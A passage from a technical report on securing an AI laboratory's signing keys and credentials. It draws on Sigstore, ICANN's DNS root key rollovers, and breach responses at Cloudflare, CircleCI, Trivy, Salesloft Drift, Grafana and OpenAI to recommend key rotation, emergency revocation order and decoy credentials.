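The HSM also lets the laboratory keep its signing records private. Sigstore's public log shows the signer's identity, the time and a hash. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but a laboratory that signed a checkpoint every hour would create 8,760 entries a year, and a competitor could work out from the timestamps when each training run started, paused and ended.

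The disadvantage is that a stolen key does more damage. A thief could sign altered models until every server stopped trusting the key, and no public record would expose the signatures. The laboratory can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each signature and by keeping its own log with trusted timestamps.

A laboratory can also run a private copy of Sigstore, which is open source. This makes sense if hundreds of automated jobs sign checkpoints, because each job gets certificates in its own name. If they all used one HSM key, an intruder who controlled any job could sign files that appeared to come from any other job. For a laboratory that signs only a few finished models a year, an HSM key is simpler and probably safer. When the laboratory releases a model, it can sign the same files again through the public Sigstore.

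### Sigstore's root keys

Sigstore relies on long-lived keys of its own, even though its signers don't need them. To check a signature, a program needs the public keys of the certificate service, the log and the timestamp service. It gets them from a list signed with Sigstore's root keys. The certificate service's own certificate lasts ten years, and anyone who stole the service's private key could issue certificates in any signer's name.

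Five people from different organizations each hold one root key on a separate hardware device, and at least three of them must sign each new list. Unlike the two shares in split knowledge, these are complete keys, so nobody has to combine them on one machine. If each key has an independent chance p of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

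With p at 2 percent, this is about one in 13,000, compared with one in 50 for a single key. The same formula gives the risk of accidental loss, because the group can no longer sign if it loses three keys. If a key needed both of two shares, and each had a 2 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing the key would be about 4 percent. These figures understate the risk if one flaw affects all five devices.

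Sigstore replaces root keys using The Update Framework, a design for delivering software updates securely. A root file lists the trusted root keys, the number of signatures required, a version number and an expiry date. Each new version of the file needs signatures from at least three keys on the previous version's list and three on its own. A key on both lists counts toward both totals. Signatures from the old keys authorize the change, and signatures from the new keys show that enough of the new holders can sign.

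A computer that last saw version 5 of the root file downloads versions 6, 7 and 8 in order and checks each against the one before, so it can catch up after a long time offline. The expiry date prevents an attacker from supplying an old root file indefinitely, for example one that still lists a stolen key.

If a thief steals one root key, the other holders can sign a new file that leaves it out. A thief who steals three can write the next version of the file and exclude the real holders. Users would then need new software from a source that doesn't depend on those keys.

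Sigstore's list of service keys also includes retired ones, with the dates they were in use. Without the retired keys, a program in 2031 couldn't check a 2026 signature if Sigstore had changed its certificate service's key in the meantime.

### The DNS root key

The best evidence on replacing a root key comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and many check signatures on the answers. These resolvers store the public half of the DNS root key.

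The nonprofit ICANN manages the root key through its IANA department. About four times a year, staff and community volunteers hold a key ceremony at one of two secure sites. At least three of the site's seven volunteers must take part before staff can activate the HSM. The root key then signs the working keys that will protect the top level of DNS for three months, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

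ICANN has changed the root key twice. The dates come from Wessels, in *KSK Rollover Post-Analysis*, from the ceremony list and from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*:

| Step | Change from 2010 key to 2017 key | Change from 2017 key to 2024 key |
|---|---|---|
| Generate new key | October 27, 2016 | April 26, 2024 |
| Publish new key in DNS | July 11, 2017 | January 11, 2025 |
| Start signing with new key | October 11, 2018, a year late | October 11, 2026 |
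| Revoke old key | January 11, 2019 | January 11, 2027 (planned) |
| Remove old key from DNS | March 22, 2019 | March 22, 2027 (planned) |

APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that the old key signs the new one, and that most resolvers start trusting the new key after seeing it for 30 days. If a thief who has the old key publishes a false new one, the delay gives ICANN time to react before resolvers trust it.

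ICANN planned to switch to a new DNS root key in October 2017 but postponed two weeks beforehand, because reports from resolvers suggested that some didn't have the new key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes the reports as noisy. Some resolvers listed trusted keys that had never been used for the root, and others sent reports that conflicted with their earlier ones. ICANN and Verisign, which helps run the DNS root, used the extra year to contact developers and operators who had not updated their software. After the switch in 2018, ICANN reported minimal disruption.

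Requests for the root keys rose from about 15 million to 75 million a day after the switch to the new key. They rose again after the old key's revocation in January 2019, which everyone involved had expected to have no visible effect. By March 21 they had reached 1.15 billion a day, nearly 7 percent of the traffic to Verisign's root servers, according to Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019).

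**The 2026 change.** ICANN intended to replace the key every three years, but the 2017 key stayed in use for eight. The pandemic interrupted the key ceremonies. ICANN then had to abandon a key it generated in 2023 because the manufacturer of its HSMs was about to stop supporting them. It bought HSMs from another supplier and generated the 2024 key in them.

Two measurements taken before the switch differed widely. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their keys trusted the new key. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, tested users instead, and in April 2026 it could confirm trust in the new key for fewer than 20 percent of those whose resolvers check signatures. APNIC considered its own result improbable, partly because its test couldn't distinguish a missing key from several other problems.

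The outcome supports the higher figure. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports ICANN's October 15 announcement that the key change was completed as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. If most of the resolvers in APNIC's test had lacked the new key, widespread failures would have been obvious by then.

Some resolvers still trust the 2010 key, years after its revocation. APNIC reports a share of about 0.5 percent in March 2025, while Wessels and Arends found about 3.5 percent in July 2026. The samples may differ, so the share isn't necessarily growing. APNIC suggests that old copies of the key may persist in operating system updates. Revocation doesn't protect systems that miss or ignore it, so the owner also has to destroy the private key. ICANN plans to delete the 2017 key on April 29, 2027, and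 generate its successor the next day.

ICANN also wants to change the root key's algorithm. ICANN (2026) summarizes public comments on the plan. One of the main objections was to a proposal to shorten the RSA working key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. The working key lasts only three months, but that hardly makes up for the lost length.

### How to replace a root key

To replace the root key that its servers use to check model files and software, a laboratory can follow much the same steps as for a login signing key. It publishes the new public key early, configures servers to trust both keys for a while, switches to the new key, then revokes and destroys the old one.

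ICANN's experience suggests further precautions. The keyholders should create the new key in an HSM that the manufacturer will support for longer than the key's planned life. After the switch, they should keep the old private key available in case the change fails. After they revoke the old key, staff should watch for unexpected traffic and errors.

Before revoking the old key, the laboratory must make sure that doing so won't invalidate old model files it still needs. It can keep accepting their trusted timestamps or re-sign their manifests with the new key.

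The laboratory can replace its root key faster than ICANN can because it controls its own servers. With 10,000 servers, 95 percent adoption would leave 500 unable to load a newly signed model, so the laboratory should require every server to confirm that it has the new key before the switch. That might take weeks, whereas ICANN left 21 months between publishing the 2024 key and using it. The laboratory can also publish the next root key years in advance and keep the private half offline. Then, if someone steals the current key, the servers will already trust its replacement.

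## Emergency replacement of credentials after a theft

ICANN can spend years preparing to replace one root key, but a company that discovers a break-in may have to replace thousands of credentials within days, without knowing which ones the intruder has. Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, had to do this in October 2023 after a break-in at Okta, its login provider. It missed four credentials, and an intruder used them the next month.

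### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

On October 18, 2023, an intruder used a token stolen from Okta to enter Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare noticed more than 24 hours before Okta warned it, contained the intrusion and set out to replace every credential that might have leaked. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) reports that the company missed one service token and three service accounts "out of thousands" because staff wrongly believed that nothing used them.

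| Missed credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an outside service | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its wiki and bug database |
| Account for Smartsheet, another outside service | Administrator access to the bug database |
| Bitbucket account | Source code |
| AWS account | An isolated environment with no customer data |

The intruder started probing on November 14, 27 days after the Okta theft. They read 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug tickets, including some about replacing secrets and the response to the Okta breach. They also viewed 120 code repositories and packed 76 of them into archives. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the archives had left its network but treated them as stolen. Prince and colleagues found no evidence that the intruder reached customer databases or AI models, and they believe a state was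 responsible.

By the time Cloudflare noticed the intruder, the intruder no longer depended on the four credentials. They had created an Atlassian account that looked like a normal employee's on November 16 and installed Sliver, a remote-control tool, on November 22. An automated alert went off at 16:00 on November 23. Staff disabled the Smartsheet account 35 minutes later and the fake employee account 48 minutes after that, but didn't remove Sliver until 11:59 the next day.

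Cloudflare then replaced all of its production credentials (more than 5,000), examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. The work occupied much of its technical staff for nearly six weeks.

Staff believed that nothing used the four credentials, which was a good reason to revoke them. Revocation would have broken nothing if they were right, and otherwise a failing program would have shown them who depended on the credential. Automatic replacement every 30 days would also have helped. Each credential would have had about a 10 percent chance of still working 27 days after the theft, although an intruder who knew the schedule might have acted sooner.

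### Finding every credential

Suppose a company has N credentials and its staff find and replace a share c of them. The expected number they miss, and the chance that they miss none, are

$$N(1-c), \qquad c^N$$

If staff must replace 5,000 credentials and have a 99.9 percent chance of replacing each one, they miss five on average and have only a 0.7 percent chance of missing none. For a 95 percent chance of missing none, they would need about a 99.999 percent chance of replacing each one. The 0.7 and 95 percent figures assume that staff miss each credential independently. In practice, one wrong assumption can make them miss several, as it did at Cloudflare.

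Reducing the number of credentials that staff must find is easier than reaching 99.999 percent coverage. If 4,500 of the 5,000 credentials expire within an hour, staff have to find only the other 500. At 99.9 percent coverage, the chance of finding all 500 rises to 61 percent.

A company can also revoke credentials by a rule, without a complete list of them. CircleCI, which runs automated jobs that build and test software, did this in January 2023 after an intruder stole customers' secrets. It revoked every personal access token created before midnight on January 5, with or without evidence that the intruder had copied the token. A rule like this covers forgotten tokens, as long as the issuing system records when it created them.

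Grafana Labs (2026), which makes software for monitoring computer systems, describes what can happen when staff decide case by case which credentials to replace. In May 2026, attackers hid malicious code in TanStack, a collection of open-source software. Grafana detected the activity on May 11 and quickly replaced many of the tokens its automated jobs used, but it missed one because staff had judged that the job using it was unaffected. The attackers used that token to download the company's code. On May 16 they demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

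An inventory should record each credential's owner, where its copies are, what it opens, when a program last used it and whether it can create other credentials. Staff can compile it from the issuing systems and from scans of code, wikis and support tickets. They can then estimate how much is missing by comparing it with a second list, such as the credentials that appear in a month of access logs. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ credentials, and m appear on both, an estimate of the total is

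$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If the inventory lists 4,900 credentials, the logs show 2,000, and 1,990 of those are in the inventory, the estimated total is 4,925. About 25 are therefore missing from the inventory. Ten of these appear in the logs, so about 15 remain unknown. The true number of unknown credentials is probably higher, because rarely used credentials are likely to be missing from both lists.

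Drills show how long a full replacement takes and what it breaks. CircleCI needed just over a week to replace its customers' GitHub tokens, even though GitHub raised its limits on automated requests to speed up the work. A drill could have revealed in advance that those limits would slow the replacement. Microsoft avoided rotation after 2021 for fear of an outage, and drills make staff less likely to do the same.

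A drill is a weak test of whether staff can find every credential that needs replacing. If the security team hides 50 harmless test credentials and staff find them all, the result shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that staff find at least 94 percent of credentials. Showing at the same confidence that they find at least 99.9 percent would require hiding about 3,000 test credentials, and staff would have to find every one.

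### Why revocation comes before replacement

On December 29, 2022, a customer reported suspicious activity to CircleCI. The company began replacing GitHub tokens at 04:00 on December 31, before it knew how the intruder had got in. Malware on an engineer's laptop had stolen a logged-in session, which let the intruder act as the engineer without a password or second factor. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could reach the databases that held customers' tokens and keys. The stolen data was encrypted, but the intruder had also taken encryption keys from a running process.

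CircleCI cut off the engineer's access at 16:35 on January 4, more than four and a half days after it started replacing tokens. If replacement takes W hours at a steady pace and the intruder can read the new credentials for the first r hours, they can copy a share r/W of them. For CircleCI that share would be

$$\frac{108.6}{171.5} \approx 63\%$$

CircleCI found no intruder activity after December 22, so the intruder probably stole none of the new tokens. The company still told customers to trust only secrets they had entered after January 5, so a customer who had replaced a secret on January 2 had to replace it again.

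In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from the automated jobs of Trivy, a free security scanner owned by Aqua Security. The maintainers replaced credentials on March 1, but the attackers still had some valid ones, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On March 19, the attackers published a version of Trivy that stole its users' credentials. The maintainers contained that attack in about three hours, but on March 22 the attackers got back in, published more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

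OSV's security advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* says the maintainers didn't revoke all the old credentials at once, so the attackers could have used one that still worked to steal the new ones. Mondoo's version of the advisory says the replacement took a few days. Nobody has confirmed that the attackers stole new credentials this way. They may instead have kept an old one that the maintainers missed.

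These cases support the following order:

1. **Remove the intruder's access.** Staff disconnect infected machines, disable every account the intruder controls or created, and block outgoing traffic from the weight store. They rebuild the machines before reconnecting them.
2. **Revoke the issuing keys.** This includes the signing keys for login tokens and any administrator credential that can create others.
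3. **Revoke derived credentials and live sessions.** A new password doesn't necessarily end a session that is already open.
4. **Issue replacements.** New credentials go only to clean machines.
5. **Search the logs.** Staff look for any use of the old credentials since the earliest possible date of theft. If they find another account or machine under the intruder's control, they return to the first step.
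6. **Confirm that the old credentials fail.** Staff try them against every service that used to accept them.

If the company issues new credentials before it removes the intruder's access to the places where they are stored, the intruder can read the new ones too. If it revokes tokens before it revokes the key that signs them, the intruder can sign more. Revoking the signing key first also protects against omissions from the company's list of tokens, because once services reject the old key, they reject every token it signed, including those that nobody recorded.

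Before the second step, staff should prepare a replacement for the issuing key on a clean machine and set up an emergency login that doesn't depend on the system they are about to shut down. Otherwise they may lock themselves out too. They should also carry out the first three steps as close together as possible, because delays between them give an intruder time to prepare other ways in. Cloudflare's intruder made the fake employee account as a fallback in case staff disabled the Smartsheet account.

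The last step is to check that the old credential no longer works, which requires trying to log in with it. CircleCI added a field that shows customers when they last changed a stored secret, but this only confirms that CircleCI holds a new value. The outside service may still accept the old one.

### Credentials held by suppliers

A company can't follow this order alone when a supplier holds the stolen credentials. Salesloft, which sold an AI website chatbot called Drift, kept tokens that let it read customers' records in Salesforce, a service for managing sales and support. According to The Record, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and later stole the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

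*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thief stole data from Salesforce customers from August 8 through at least August 18, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. A co-author told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20. On August 28, Google widened its warning to cover every token stored in Drift or connected to it.

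Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, says the thief copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on August 17. Nobody told Cloudflare until August 23. Customers had pasted credentials into some of the cases, and Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens there. It found and replaced these tokens between August 26 and 29, so they stayed valid for 9 to 12 days after the theft, though Cloudflare saw no sign of misuse.

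The company disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and reconnected them one at a time with new secrets, which it now replaces weekly. A secret stolen once from a supplier therefore stops working within a week, even if the supplier never reports the theft. An AI laboratory's inventory should therefore include the credentials its suppliers hold, and none of those credentials should give access to the weight store.

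### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or canary token, looks useful but opens nothing. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt is a sign of theft. In April 2025, an intruder exploited an automated job at Grafana and deleted the traces of the attack. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) credits decoys with revealing the trail. The company then replaced all the exposed credentials and used decoys more widely.

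Suppose a server holds 20 real credentials and 5 decoys, and a thief tries 4 of the 25 at random. The chance of an alarm is

$$1 - \binom{20}{4} \Big/ \binom{25}{4} \approx 62\%$$

A thief who tests every stolen credential will set off an alarm by trying a decoy. Automated testing is common, and the Drift thief used a popular scanning tool to check whether a Cloudflare token worked. But a careful thief who already knows which credential gives access to the weights may never try a decoy.

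Decoy credentials can also warn staff after an incomplete replacement. If staff leave a few on systems the intruder has visited, an attempt to use one shows that somebody still has the stolen data. Failed attempts to use revoked credentials show the same thing, if services record them. An alarm doesn't identify the working credential that staff missed, so they still need the inventory.

### When to delay revocation

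OpenAI twice chose to leave a signing certificate valid for about a month after it might have leaked. The certificate shows that a Mac app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI describes these decisions in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) and *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The TanStack attack also hit Grafana and, according to The Hacker News (2026), the French AI company Mistral AI.

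| | Axios, a software library | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's notice | April 10, 2026 | May 13, 2026 |
| Where the malicious code ran | A job for signing Mac apps, on March 31 | Two employees' devices |
| What it stole | Probably not the certificate | A limited number of credentials from code repositories |
| Certificates replaced | Mac | Mac, Windows, iOS and Android |
| Misuse found | None | None |
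| Date set for revoking the old Mac certificate | May 8 | June 12 |

OpenAI didn't revoke the certificate at once because Macs would then have blocked new downloads and first launches of its existing apps, and it wanted to give users time to update. In the meantime, it stopped new notarizations under the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's approval of an app, and Macs by default block newly downloaded apps without it. A thief with the certificate could still sign a fake app, but users would have to override that block to open it. OpenAI also checked all past notarizations and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found misuse.

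The app versions in the two notices imply that OpenAI had to replace the new April certificate after only about a month. After the Axios attack, the company had started introducing protections, including a waiting period before computers install newly released packages, but the two employees' devices didn't have these protections yet.

The delay was reasonable because a separate control already blocked most misuse, and OpenAI could see attempts to get around it. A stolen credential for the weight store usually has no such backstop, and a later revocation can't recover copied weights. Let p be the chance that a thief has a working credential, q the chance that they copy the model before a delayed revocation, L the loss from a copied model and O the cost of an outage. Immediate revocation is worthwhile if

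$$p \times q \times L > O$$

If revocation idled 20,000 accelerators for eight hours at $3 an hour each, it would cost $480,000. If L is $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, the laboratory should then revoke at once if p × q is above about 0.6 percent. An eight-hour stoppage of a service that earns $10 billion a year would cost about $9.1 million, which raises the threshold to 12 percent. Both thresholds should be lower in practice, because training cost leaves out harm to the public.

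Revoking a storage credential does not have to cause a full outage. A server that has already loaded the model can keep answering requests, and a training run can save checkpoints to local disks until it gets a new credential. The laboratory can therefore revoke storage access immediately and then restore it one group of machines at a time. If the intruder controls the servers, the laboratory has to disconnect them, because the intruder can read the weights from memory.

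Grafana accepted a longer interruption and froze its code repositories. According to Grafana Labs, it began reopening them on May 26, and staff reviewed each repository and moved it to short-lived credentials before reopening it.

A laboratory should set its thresholds for revoking credentials in advance and let the staff on duty act without waiting for an executive. Cloudflare's staff disabled the Smartsheet account 68 minutes before the company formally declared an incident.
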